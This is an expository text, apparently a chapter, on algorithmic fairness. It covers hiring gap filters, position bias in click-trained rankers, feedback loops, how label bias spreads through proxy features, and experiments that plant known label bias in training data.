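The main evidence on gap filters comes from *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany for the report. Of the employers who answered the question about gaps, 48 percent filtered out candidates for middle-skills jobs who had been out of work for more than six months. The report lists common reasons for such gaps, including a difficult pregnancy,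 illness, a sick relative and a military spouse's relocation.

This figure covers only employers whose recruitment software ranked or filtered candidates. About 63 percent of employers surveyed had recruitment software, and 94 percent of those used it to rank or filter middle-skills candidates. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 28 percent of all employers surveyed. In the Harvard Gazette's *new study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021), Joseph Fuller said that half the companies in the United States have such a filter, which is more than the published figure supports.

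The survey also did not measure how many men and women the filters removed, so the 5 and 15 in the example are only an illustration. Of the employers surveyed, 88 percent agreed that their process rejected qualified candidates for high-skills jobs because they did not match the exact criteria, and 94 percent said the same of middle-skills jobs. There appears to have been no comparable survey since, and many employers have changed their software, so nobody knows how common gap filters are now.

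Fixed categories can exclude people even when no rule rejects them. If a database has a gender field with only two values, a non-binary applicant has to choose a wrong value, leave the field blank or give up on the form. A recruiter who searches for women to broaden a shortlist won't find anyone who left the field blank. An auditor using the same database can't calculate a selection rate for non-binary applicants, so any disadvantage they suffer won't appear in the audit. Adding a third value lets these applicants answer correctly, though the group may be too small for reliable statistics.

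### Clicks as labels

Once a system has shown its results, it can use the clicks as labels for training. Suppose two results are equally relevant. Users look at the first with probability 0.6 and at the second with probability 0.3, and they click half the time they look. The click rates are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A system that treats clicks as relevance will learn that the first result is twice as relevant as the second, a distortion called position bias.

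Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for position bias by dividing each click by the probability that the user looked at that position. Clicks on positions that users look at less often therefore count for more. For example, if users look at the first result in 60% of 1,000 searches and the second in 30%, then 300 clicks on the first and 150 on the second both become 500 after correction (300/0.6 and 150/0.3). To estimate these probabilities, Joachims and colleagues ran a small experiment that randomly moved results from different ranks to the top. Their method substantially improved results on a working search engine.

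The correction depends on several assumptions:

- **Every relevant result has some chance of being seen.** Dividing by a small probability is possible, but no correction can recover clicks on a person whom a filter removed.
- **The probability of looking depends only on rank.** *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) shows that this fails when users differ in both what they search for and how they read results. Suppose the average recruiter looks at second place with probability 0.3, but the recruiters hiring for one job are in a hurry and look with probability 0.1. Their click rate for an equally relevant candidate in second place is 0.05, which the correction turns into 0.17 instead of 0.5.
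- **Users click on every relevant result they look at.** In practice they often stop after one or two, according to *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025). Good results then get too little credit in searches that return many of them.

More elaborate corrections relax some of these assumptions, but *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) proves that corrections of this family can be unbiased only for click behaviour based on affine transformations. Roughly, the click rate has to equal the relevance times one number, plus another number. This covers users who sometimes click on the top result just because it is at the top, but not every plausible way of clicking.

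A more basic limit, and the one that matters most for social bias, is that this theory defines "relevance" as how likely users are to click on a result once they have looked at it. Suppose recruiters who look at equally qualified candidates click on 50 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. A perfect correction for position will recover exactly those rates. They accurately reflect the recruiters' preferences, including any prejudice, so a ranker trained on the corrected clicks will put the men first.

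Even the effect of position can be impossible to estimate from ordinary records. In the original example, the click rates of 0.30 and 0.15 would also occur if users looked at both positions with probability 0.6 and the second result were half as relevant as the first. If the engine always shows the results in the same order, both explanations fit the data perfectly. Swapping the results would show which is right, because the second result's click rate at the top would be 0.30 if position caused the difference and 0.15 if relevance did.

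Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied this problem in two-tower models, which companies often use to learn from clicks. One part of the model estimates relevance from a result's content, and the other estimates the effect of its position. The paper proves that the model can separate the two effects only if some results appear at different ranks, or if results with similar features do. In candidate search, if an old ranker always placed men above women with similar résumés, it might be impossible to tell from the click records whether the women got fewer clicks because of their sex or because of their position. The paper also finds that the old ranking can amplify errors when the model describes users' behaviour imperfectly and its errors are related to where results appear.

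Researchers have tested most of these corrections with simulated clicks, which are generated to satisfy the assumptions. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) used real data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, which released records of 1.2 billion search sessions along with experts' ratings of some results. The clicks showed a clear position bias. Correcting for it reliably improved predictions of what users would click on, but did not consistently improve the rankings as judged by the experts. The choice of training method and features made a larger difference. One possible explanation is that experts and users want different things, in which case neither clicks nor expert ratings can simply be treated as the correct labels.

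### When retraining makes differences grow

A ranker that learns from clicks on its own results can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose two results have relevances of 0.50 and 0.49, and users look at the top position with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3. If the better result is on top, the click rates are 0.300 and 0.147, so a 2 percent difference in relevance becomes a twofold difference in clicks. Retraining on these clicks keeps the same order and the same click rates, so the difference doesn't grow further. If the worse result starts on top, it gets a click rate of 0.294 and the better one gets 0.150, and a ranker trained on raw clicks will never correct the order. Dividing each click rate by the probability that users look at that position gives 0.49 and 0.50, and the ranker will swap the two results.

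Differences can keep growing when a model's decisions become its training labels. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate this with photographs of women in healthcare that contain no clue to whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. Suppose the training data contain 2,000 photographs labelled "nurse" and 1,000 labelled "doctor". A classifier that always chooses the more likely label will call every new photograph a nurse. If users post 1,000 photographs with these labels and the company adds them to the training data, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67 to 75 percent, and after another 1,000 it reaches 80 percent. A model that instead labels a random two-thirds of the new photographs "nurse" will keep the share at 67 percent, though it will make more mistakes.

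New labels from people limit the growth. Suppose each round adds *m* examples with human labels and *k* with labels from the model, and the model exaggerates the pattern in its training data by at most δ. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the total exaggeration can never exceed

(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ

This follows from a simple calculation. Let *b* be the exaggeration in the training data after many rounds, when the new examples far outnumber the original ones. The model adds δ, so its labels have an exaggeration of *b* + δ, while the human labels have none. The mixture is stable when *b* = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (*b* + δ), which gives *b* = (*k*/*m*)δ. The model's own exaggeration is *b* + δ, which equals the formula. If the model supplies 80 percent of new labels and δ is 1 percentage point, the limit is 5 points, however often the company retrains. If people supply no new labels, there is no limit.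 The proof assumes that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

Taori and Hashimoto's experiments produced both stable and unstable loops. In one experiment, half of the training images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the classifier labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80 percent of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. The other experiment used photographs of people doing various activities. For activities in which women were the majority, they made up about 70 percent of the people in the original labels, but the first model labelled 90 percent of people as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 percent with the larger share of automatic labels and 95 percent with the smaller one, so most of the increase came from the first model, before any feedback. For activities in which men were the majority, the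 predictions became more male. The overall numbers of men and women could therefore stay about the same while the stereotypes became stronger.

The way a system chooses its output also mattered when Taori and Hashimoto trained a language model on its own text. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. When the model chose words at random from the likely ones, the average count per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the theoretical limit. A ranker that always puts the highest scores first resembles the second method more than the first, but we can't infer the size of its bias from these counts.

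These models are better at identifying the conditions for growth than at predicting what a particular search engine will do. They assume that the same kinds of photographs keep arriving and that people's labels don't depend on the model. But recruiters see the ranker's order before they decide whom to contact, so their decisions are only partly independent of it. Employers learn how well people perform only if they hire them. Search companies also change their features, rating instructions and ranking methods between rounds. To calculate the limit for a working engine, a researcher would need to know how much the model exaggerates and what share of its new labels people would have given without seeing its results. Ordinary click records don't contain that share, and estimating it would require an experiment that hides or randomises the ranking for some users.

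## Theory of classifiers: how biased labels act through features

Like a ranker trained on clicks, a classifier trained on managers' ratings can reproduce people's prejudices. It can't separate the quality of the work from the managers' opinion of it without added information about how the ratings came about.

Researchers often write that information down as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. Mhasawade and colleagues draw diagrams with four parts. In hiring, these would be the applicant's features, such as experience; the true outcome, such as how well the person would do the job; the recorded label, such as a manager's rating; and the protected attribute, such as sex. The simplest diagram contains the chain

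features → true outcome → recorded label

The label is biased if sex affects it other than through the true outcome. For example, if the label is a rating of someone's work and the true outcome is how good the work was, the label is biased if women get lower ratings than men who did equally good work. A lower average rating for all women is not enough to show bias, because the average also depends on how good each group's work was. Sex may also be correlated with the features, for example if more of the men have worked as engineers, but that alone doesn't make the label biased.

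Some labels are recorded before the outcome they stand in for. A company that can't wait three years to see how people perform might use their scores on a training course as the label. This label is unbiased if men and women with the same score go on to do equally well. If managers give the women worse assignments after the course, the same score will predict different performance for men and women, even if the examiners were fair.

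### Why one group's records look worse

Suppose the women in a company's files have lower ratings than the men. The diagram helps to separate several explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Sex affected the label directly | Managers gave women lower ratings for equally good work |
| Mismeasured feature | A feature is less accurate for one group | "Days worked in the past three years" understates the reliability of women who took maternity leave |
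| Unrepresentative sample | The files contain too few typical members of one group | The company employed only a few women, all in one department |
| Real difference produced by past injustice | The records are accurate, but earlier discrimination changed the facts | Earlier employers kept women out of technical jobs, so they have less experience and find the work harder |

The maternity example comes from *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to lending. The paper also describes how discrimination can limit a group's job opportunities and so its income, which makes its members more likely to default on loans. A model that predicts these defaults is correct about the world as it is. Whether a lender should instead estimate how people would have repaid without the discrimination is a moral question, and improving the labels can't resolve it.

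An unrepresentative sample matters most when groups differ in how features relate to the outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that a model trained only on white men could still work for everyone if that relationship were the same across groups. When it differs and the labels are accurate, fitting a separate model for each group can solve the problem.

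### How label bias reaches the scores

Isley and colleagues proved how much of a label's bias a model passes on. The recorded label is *Y* + *B*, where *Y* is an applicant's true score and *B* is the error. For example, raters might score men 1 point too high on average and women 1 point too low. The proof assumes that the error depends only on the applicant's sex, apart from chance. It also assumes that the model has learned the average label for every set of features it can tell apart.

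1. For applicants with features *x*, the model predicts their average recorded label. This is their average true score, μ(*x*), plus their average error.
2. The average error depends on how many of these applicants are men. If the share is π(*x*), the average error is π(*x*) × *b*ₘ + (1 − π(*x*)) × *b*𝒻, where *b*ₘ is the average error for men and *b*𝒻 the average error for women.
3. The prediction is therefore μ(*x*) + *b*𝒻 + (*b*ₘ − *b*𝒻) × π(*x*).
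4. A correspondence test subtracts the prediction for the female version of a file from the prediction for the male version. The separate *b*𝒻 cancels, which leaves

correspondence gap = gap with true labels + (*b*ₘ − *b*𝒻) × average[π(male version) − π(female version)]

The last factor is how far changing the signals shifts the model's implicit estimate of the applicant's sex. The model isn't trained to estimate sex, but it does so in effect because features that are more common among men come with higher labels in the training data.

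In the example the label gap is 1 − (−1) = 2 points. Suppose an applicant's true score is 12. If the features reveal sex almost perfectly, π might be 0.95 for the male version of the file and 0.05 for the female version. The predictions are then 12 − 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 12.9 and 12 − 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 11.1, so the difference of 0.9 in π reproduces 1.8 points of the 2-point label gap. If the features reveal little, so that π is 0.55 for one version and 0.45 for the other, the predictions are 12.1 and 11.9. The labels are as biased as before, but the predictions differ by only 0.2 points because π differs by only 0.1.

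Ordinary text embeddings are close to the first case. For applications to a master's programme, Isley and colleagues measured a shift of 0.91 with a commercial embedding model from OpenAI and 0.67 with an open-source one. If the labels had a 2-point gap, models using these embeddings would reproduce about 1.8 and 1.3 points of it, respectively. The formula describes an ideal model with unlimited data, but the paper shows that a nearly identical formula holds for ridge regression, a common linear model, on a dataset of ordinary size. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, follow it less closely.

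The two parts of the formula can also cancel each other out. The 0.64-point gap in favour of female versions, mentioned earlier, came from the OpenAI-based model trained on the programme's actual scores. If raters had favoured men by 0.7 points, label bias would have cancelled the gap (0.7 × 0.91 = 0.64), and a correspondence test would have found nothing. Finding no gap therefore doesn't prove that the labels are unbiased.

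### When the error depends on more than group

Raters may underrate some women more than others. Suppose they underrate women in engineering by 4 points and other women not at all, and half of the applicants of each sex are engineers. The average label gap is 2 points, as before. If the features record occupation and shift the model's guess of sex by 0.9, the model scores the female version of an engineer's file 3.6 points lower than the male version, and scores both versions of any other file the same. The average penalty of 1.8 points doesn't show that only female engineers bear it.

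The error may also depend on a feature rather than on sex. Suppose raters give every engineering graduate 2 undeserved points, and 60 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women have engineering degrees. Men's labels are too high by 1.2 points on average and women's by 0.6. A model that has the degree as a feature will learn to add the 2 points. As with the penalty for employment gaps, the correspondence gap is zero, but women as a group lose 0.6 points relative to men.

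Isley and colleagues also tested a version in which the labels favoured graduates in business, economics and engineering, most of whom were men in their data. A model limited to features that admissions officers considered relevant still had almost no correspondence gap, but it overvalued those degrees. The more strongly the labels favoured them, the lower the true scores of the applicants it selected. Limiting the features worked against errors tied to sex itself but couldn't remove an error tied to a feature that belonged in the model.

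### Biased scores from accurate labels

The first term of the formula, the gap with true labels, need not be zero. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, Isley and colleagues give a second formula:

correspondence gap = sum over all features of (average change when the signals of sex change) × (weight)

This formula can hold even when the labels are correct. The model may give weight to a word such as "she" because the word is a proxy for information missing from the data.

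Suppose that years of personal programming projects add 2 points to job performance, and that 50 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants have done them. The application form has no question about projects. If the text reveals sex and contains no other clue to the projects, the best available prediction adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 point for a man and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points for a woman. Changing the sex on any file from female to male therefore raises its score by 0.4 points, although every label is accurate. A woman who has done the projects gets 0.6 points for something worth 2. If the form included a question about projects, sex would add no further information to the prediction, and the 0.4-point gap would disappear.

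Label bias could produce the same 0.4 points, so a correspondence test can't show whether a model's problem is biased labels or missing features. Isley and colleagues make this point about Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool. Most people attribute its penalty for the word "women's" to biased hiring records, but missing features could also have caused it. The distinction matters because asking about projects would fix the missing features but might do nothing about biased labels.

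Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) proves a more general version of the missing-feature result. In its model, an applicant's true value depends on features and not on group, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that produce high values. A simplified scoring rule ignores some features and gives all applicants who match on the rest the average of their true values.

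Their example is a college that stops reading essays. Suppose an excellent essay is worth 10 points, and among applicants with otherwise identical files, 40 percent of the advantaged group and 20 percent of the disadvantaged group write one. While the college reads the essays, it has no use for group membership. Once it stops, its best guess of the essay's value is 4 points for an advantaged applicant and 2 for a disadvantaged one. A college that wants accurate scores now has a reason to consider group membership, and doing so lowers the disadvantaged group's share of places.

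Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved that any simplification that groups together applicants of different true value can be replaced by a rule that is both more accurate and more favourable to the disadvantaged group. To prove this, they look within a group of lumped applicants for disadvantaged applicants who are better than the group's average, or advantaged ones who are worse. Giving either kind their own score raises both the average quality of those admitted and the disadvantaged group's share. The hard part is showing that such a split always exists.

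They see a possible real case in "ban-the-box" laws, which forbid employers to ask applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial differences in callbacks increased where such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record used race to guess it.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

An employer worried about the 2-point label gap might delete sex from the data. This changes only the implicit guess π in the decomposition, and only to the extent that the remaining features don't reveal sex. Several weak clues can together reveal it. Suppose half the applicants are men, and three features are each twice as common among men as among women and unrelated to each other within each sex. An applicant with one of these features is a man with probability 2/3. For an applicant with all three, the odds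 are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. In experiments that varied both the amount of label bias and the strength of such proxy features, Ceccon and colleagues found that the same label bias did more damage when the proxies were stronger.

A model can often predict a person's sex from text even after the obvious signals are deleted. Isley and colleagues replaced names, pronouns and other explicit signs of sex with neutral wording, then trained a model to predict sex from embeddings of the edited text. Given a random man and a random woman, the model could tell which was which 81 percent of the time, compared with 99.6 percent for the original text. It relied on subtle regularities in the remaining writing.

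This kind of redaction guarantees a zero correspondence gap, because the male and female versions of a file become the same text, but label bias can still lower real women's predictions relative to men's. By step 3 of the derivation, label bias adds (*b*ₘ − *b*𝒻) × π(*x*) to each prediction, apart from a constant. If π averages 0.65 for real men and 0.35 for real women after redaction, a 2-point label gap lowers the women's average prediction by 2 × 0.30 = 0.6 points relative to the men's, which a correspondence test would not detect.

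A designer could go further and transform the features until they contain no information about sex. Any decision based on them would then select men and women at the same rate, whatever their qualifications. If 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men were qualified, equal selection would turn away qualified women to make room for less qualified men. Isley and colleagues add that an American court might treat the method as illegal gender balancing.

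### When the attribute helps

When labels are accurate, leaving out a protected attribute can be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with the COMPAS scores from Broward County, which do not take sex into account. Among defendants who scored 7, fewer than 50 percent of the women but more than 60 percent of the men reoffended. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A judge who detained everyone above a fixed score would therefore detain some women who were less risky than some of the men the judge released.

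Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women. The state's Supreme Court approved of this in *State v. Loomis* (2016) because separate tools make the predictions more accurate, but the court didn't rule on whether they violate equal protection.

This argument depends on the accuracy of the label. If the police were less likely to arrest women than men for the same conduct, part of the difference would be label bias in women's favour. Arrest records can't prove that the difference is real, but I expect most of it is, because two points on the score is a large difference and women's lower reoffending rate appears in many jurisdictions.

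When the label is biased, using the attribute brings more of that bias into the scores. If a hiring model uses the applicant's sex, π is exactly 1 for men and 0 for women, and the scores reproduce the full 2-point gap in the labels. Mhasawade and colleagues observed the same effect when they added race to a model that predicted health spending. At the score that qualified patients to be considered for extra care, black and white patients now had equal average spending, but the gap in their numbers of chronic conditions widened.

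### Everything but the kitchen sink

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) showed that extra features can improve a model's predictions of the recorded label while making its predictions of the true outcome worse. Many designers would give a model every feature they have and let training determine which ones are useful. The law professor Julian Nyarko summed up this view as "Let's just give the model access to as much data as possible" in Stanford Law School's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data*.

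In their main example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose that the neighbourhood affects how often people are arrested but not how often they offend. The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to arrest, and so will probably commit fewer in future. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, because the heavy policing continues. A model trained on arrests will therefore use the neighbourhood to raise the risk score of the person who is less likely to offend.

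The equations that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give in their supplement make it possible to calculate the size of the effect. Put every variable on a scale with variance 1. Let policing and offending each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and let past and future offending have a correlation of 0.4. The neighbourhood has no effect on offending. The models' predictions then have these correlations with what happens later:

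| Model | With future arrests | With future offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only, trained on arrests | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood, trained on arrests | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood, trained on offending | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Adding the neighbourhood nearly doubles the predictions' correlation with arrests but almost eliminates their correlation with offending. A developer who tested the models against arrest records would choose the second one. The third model, which can only be built with records of actual offending, predicts offending slightly better by giving the neighbourhood a negative weight, to correct for an arrest record that exaggerates offending. The neighbourhood is therefore a useful feature, and the harm comes from learning its weight from arrests instead of offending.

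The general theorem compares the mean squared errors of a full model and a smaller one, both trained on the recorded label and tested on the true outcome:

error of full model − error of smaller model = added spread − 2 × covariance

The added spread is the variation in predictions that the new features produce, and it can't be negative. The covariance measures whether, among people who are alike on the old features, the full model gives higher predictions to those with higher true outcomes. The added spread increases the error unless the predictions track the true outcomes closely enough to offset this. In the crime example, the added spread is 0.115 and the covariance is −0.024, so the full model's error is higher by 0.115 + 0.047 = 0.162.

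A simpler test follows for a single feature that the model gives a constant weight. The designer should leave the feature out if, with the other features held fixed, it goes up with the recorded label but down with the true outcome, or the reverse. The same holds if it is related to the recorded label but not to the true outcome. The test can miss some harmful features, since a feature with a weak relation in the right direction can also do more harm than good.

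Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used records of 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. The records didn't show who had actually offended again, so the team simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted simulated offending better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record. The full model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The arrest data couldn't show which assumption was right. In health data that included a measure of actual illness, a smaller model that left out past spending and demographics found more of the sickest patients than a full model did.

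### More features or fewer

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved a seemingly contradictory result, that ignoring relevant features reduces both accuracy and equity. Their theorem assumes that the scores reflect applicants' true value, while the crime example depends on a biased label. Both results are correct, and which one applies depends mostly on whether the label is biased.

If the label is accurate, or its errors are random and unrelated to the features, using every available feature is right in principle. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved that, with such random errors, an extra feature never makes an ideal model worse at predicting the true outcome. With a small dataset, an extra feature can still make predictions worse, because the model may fit patterns that arose by chance.

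Leaving information out can be a way to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If black and white applicants within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns away creditworthy people because of where they live. The remedy in this case is to include income and credit history in the scores.

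If the label is biased, the designer has to ask why each feature predicts it. A work sample probably predicts a manager's rating because it reflects the quality of the work. An applicant's postcode may predict the rating because of how managers treat people from that area. I would keep the work sample and drop the postcode unless there is evidence that it matters for the job. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues likewise advise particular caution with features that have no direct bearing on the outcome, since these tend to add little accuracy and may increase disparities. This rule can fail, since the engineering degree in the earlier example was relevant to the job and still carried the raters' bias.

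### The size of the label bias

Applying the decomposition to a real system requires the label gap, *b*ₘ − *b*𝒻. A researcher can measure the correspondence gap by rewriting files, and can estimate the shift in the guess of sex by training a second model to predict sex. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, the label gap and the effect of missing features. Suppose the shift is 0.9 and the male version of a file scores 0.9 points higher. The raters may have favoured men by 1 point, or the labels may be accurate and a missing feature may account for the whole difference. The raters may also have favoured men by 2 points, with a missing feature that offset half of that advantage.

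A method by Adriaensen and colleagues has the same limit. The designer states the bias as a rule with a probability, for example that a loan officer rejects 10 percent of the applicants from a poor neighbourhood who could repay. A classifier estimates who could repay, the rule converts this into an estimate of who got a loan, and training compares that estimate with the records. The classifier can then learn about ability to repay from biased decisions, provided the 10 percent figure is right.

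The records alone can't supply that figure. If 40 percent of applicants from the neighbourhood got loans, perhaps 40 percent could repay and the officer was fair. Or perhaps 50 percent could repay and the officer turned down a fifth of them, or 80 percent could and the officer turned down half. All three fit the records equally well, so Adriaensen and colleagues don't try to learn the probability and the classifier together from biased data. In a simulation where the true probability was 30 percent, their method was most accurate when given the right figure. Small errors in the figure did little harm, so even a rough estimate would be useful.

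Such an estimate requires cases where the true outcome is recorded, or at least a second label that is free of the bias. Mhasawade and colleagues say that their approach can't identify a biased label without an unbiased one to compare it with, and they leave open whether any method can. Crime researchers often use arrests for violent offences, believing that the police record these more evenly than drug offences, but that is again an assumption about the label. An employer is in a somewhat better position because it could ask outside raters to judge a sample of anonymous work and compare their scores with the managers' ratings. This would give an estimate of the label gap among current employees, but not among rejected applicants, who never produced any work to judge.

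## Experiments that plant a known bias in training data

Researchers can rarely tell from an employer's records how biased its labels are. They can avoid this problem by adding a bias themselves. They distort the training part of an existing dataset by a known amount, train a model on it, and test the model on unaltered data. If they change nothing else, any change in the results comes from the distortion.

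The test data must stay undistorted because a model that has learned to reject qualified women will look accurate if the test data also labels those women as unqualified.

### Missing people and wrong labels

Ceccon and colleagues used this design to compare two problems that people often blame for biased classifiers. To imitate under-representation, they removed 20 percent, 80 percent or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To imitate label bias, they kept everyone but changed the same proportions of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. A favourable label is one that brings help or avoids punishment, such as "will repay the loan" or, in a medical image, "has the disease".

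The experiments used seven datasets, one of them twice with different groups. The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and the disadvantaged group, averaged over ten runs. The models were logistic regressions for the tabular data and neural networks for the images. None of the models used the protected attribute as a feature.

| Dataset and prediction | Disadvantaged group | No change | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped |
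|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS: no new offence | Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime: low violent crime in a community | Non-white | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables: has a job | Non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
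| German: good credit risk | People aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| NIH: disease in chest X-ray | Women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: tumour in skin photograph | People with very dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

In the Adult data, which come from the 1994 US census, removing 80 percent of the women cut their share of the training data from 32 percent to about 9 percent, but the gap hardly changed. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners did as much damage as removing every woman. The results for the Crime and German data are less certain, because they varied widely between runs.

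The flipped labels harmed women almost exclusively. Women's true positive rate in the Adult data fell from 53 to 40 percent when a fifth of the labels were flipped, and to 5 percent when all of them were. The men's rate fell only from 61 to 60 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates for everyone, fell from 0.77 to 0.73, so a developer who watched only this figure could easily miss the drop for women.

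A calculation shows why a few wrong labels can do so much harm. Suppose that 60 percent of the women with a certain set of features are high earners. If a fifth of those high earners are wrongly labelled as low earners, only 48 percent of the women will be labelled as high earners. A classifier that chooses the more likely label, and can tell that these people are women, will then reject all of them. If 80 percent of the high-earning women are mislabelled, at most 20 percent of the women with any set of features will be labelled as high earners, so such a classifier will select no women.

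Removing a group from the training data sometimes made the gap smaller. In the Adult data, 45 percent of married people but only 7 percent of unmarried people earned more than $50,000. A model trained only on married people doesn't learn the lower rate, so it correctly classifies more of the unmarried high earners. With random forests, removing unmarried people from the training data raised their true positive rate from 35 to 51 percent.

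Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two distortions. In six of the eight comparisons, leaving the group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than including it with a fifth of its favourable labels wrong. They conclude that adding more people from a disadvantaged group can hurt that group if nobody checks the labels. But most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, and only the one for unmarried people was clearly larger.

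### Who bears the damage

Flipped labels widened the gap most where the other features revealed group membership. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well the features did so by training a second model to predict the protected attribute and calculating its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. For example, if a model that predicts whether someone is a man gives two men scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and two women 0.6 and 0.3, the man has the higher score in three of the four possible man-woman pairs, so the AUC is 75 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100.

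The AUC was above 93 percent for both Adult comparisons, the Crime data and the chest X-rays. These four also had the largest gaps when all labels were flipped. The AUC was below 70 percent for COMPAS and Folktables, where the gap stayed small. To check that the proxies were responsible, Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the feature most closely related to the protected attribute. The more proxies they removed, the less the gap grew when they flipped labels.

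Planted bias can harm people even when the gap between groups is small. In the COMPAS data, flipping all of the black defendants' favourable labels changed the gap only from 0.17 to 0.15. But the share of non-reoffenders whom the model classified correctly fell from 68 to 7 percent for black defendants and from 85 to 22 percent for white defendants. The model couldn't tell the groups apart well, so it applied the false labels to both. Suppose that 70 percent of people with certain features don't reoffend, and half of those non-reoffenders are black. Once the black defendants' favourable labels are all flipped, only 35 percent of people with those features still have one, so the classifier treats them all as likely to reoffend. With another type of model, a support vector classifier, both rates and the gap between them fell to zero.

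In the Folktables data, 89 percent of the people are white, so there were too few false labels to have much effect on a model that couldn't distinguish people by race.

### The data bias profile

A developer who hasn't planted a bias needs another way to detect it. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile", which describes a dataset with three numbers and can be computed without undistorted test data. They intend it partly as documentation for the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases but doesn't specify how.

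The imbalance between groups can be measured as the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. For men and women in the Adult data, this is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The AUC for predicting the protected attribute from the other features measures how strongly those features act as proxies for it.

The "separation difference" measures label bias. The developer trains a model to predict the recorded label and checks how often it ranks someone with a favourable label, such as high earnings, above someone without one. Suppose it does so for 85 percent of pairs of men and 75 percent of pairs of women, a difference of 10 points. Suppose it also ranks a high-earning man above a low-earning woman 95 percent of the time, but a high-earning woman above a low-earning man only 65 percent of the time, a difference of 30 points. The separation difference is the average of these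 two differences, 20 points or 0.20. Flipping some of the women's labels makes their labels harder to predict, so the separation difference should rise.

In tests with planted biases, each number rose with the bias it was meant to detect and stayed roughly level when the other biases increased. The exception was COMPAS, where the separation difference barely changed when labels were flipped. The profile also helped predict whether a remedy would work. Removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced the gap between married and unmarried people in the Adult data, where proxies were strong, but made almost no difference in Folktables.

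These tests don't show that a high separation difference means the labels are wrong. For example, women's incomes might be harder to predict because the features leave out something that matters more for women. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish corrupted data from accurate data about groups that differ. They give no thresholds for how much bias is too much, so for now the profile is more useful for comparing datasets than for deciding whether one is acceptable.

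### Is under-representation overrated?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised under-representation in training data. Many people would find this surprising because of a famous study of face classifiers. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that labelled a face as male or female. Their test set contained photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The programs made mistakes on the following shares of each group:

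| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

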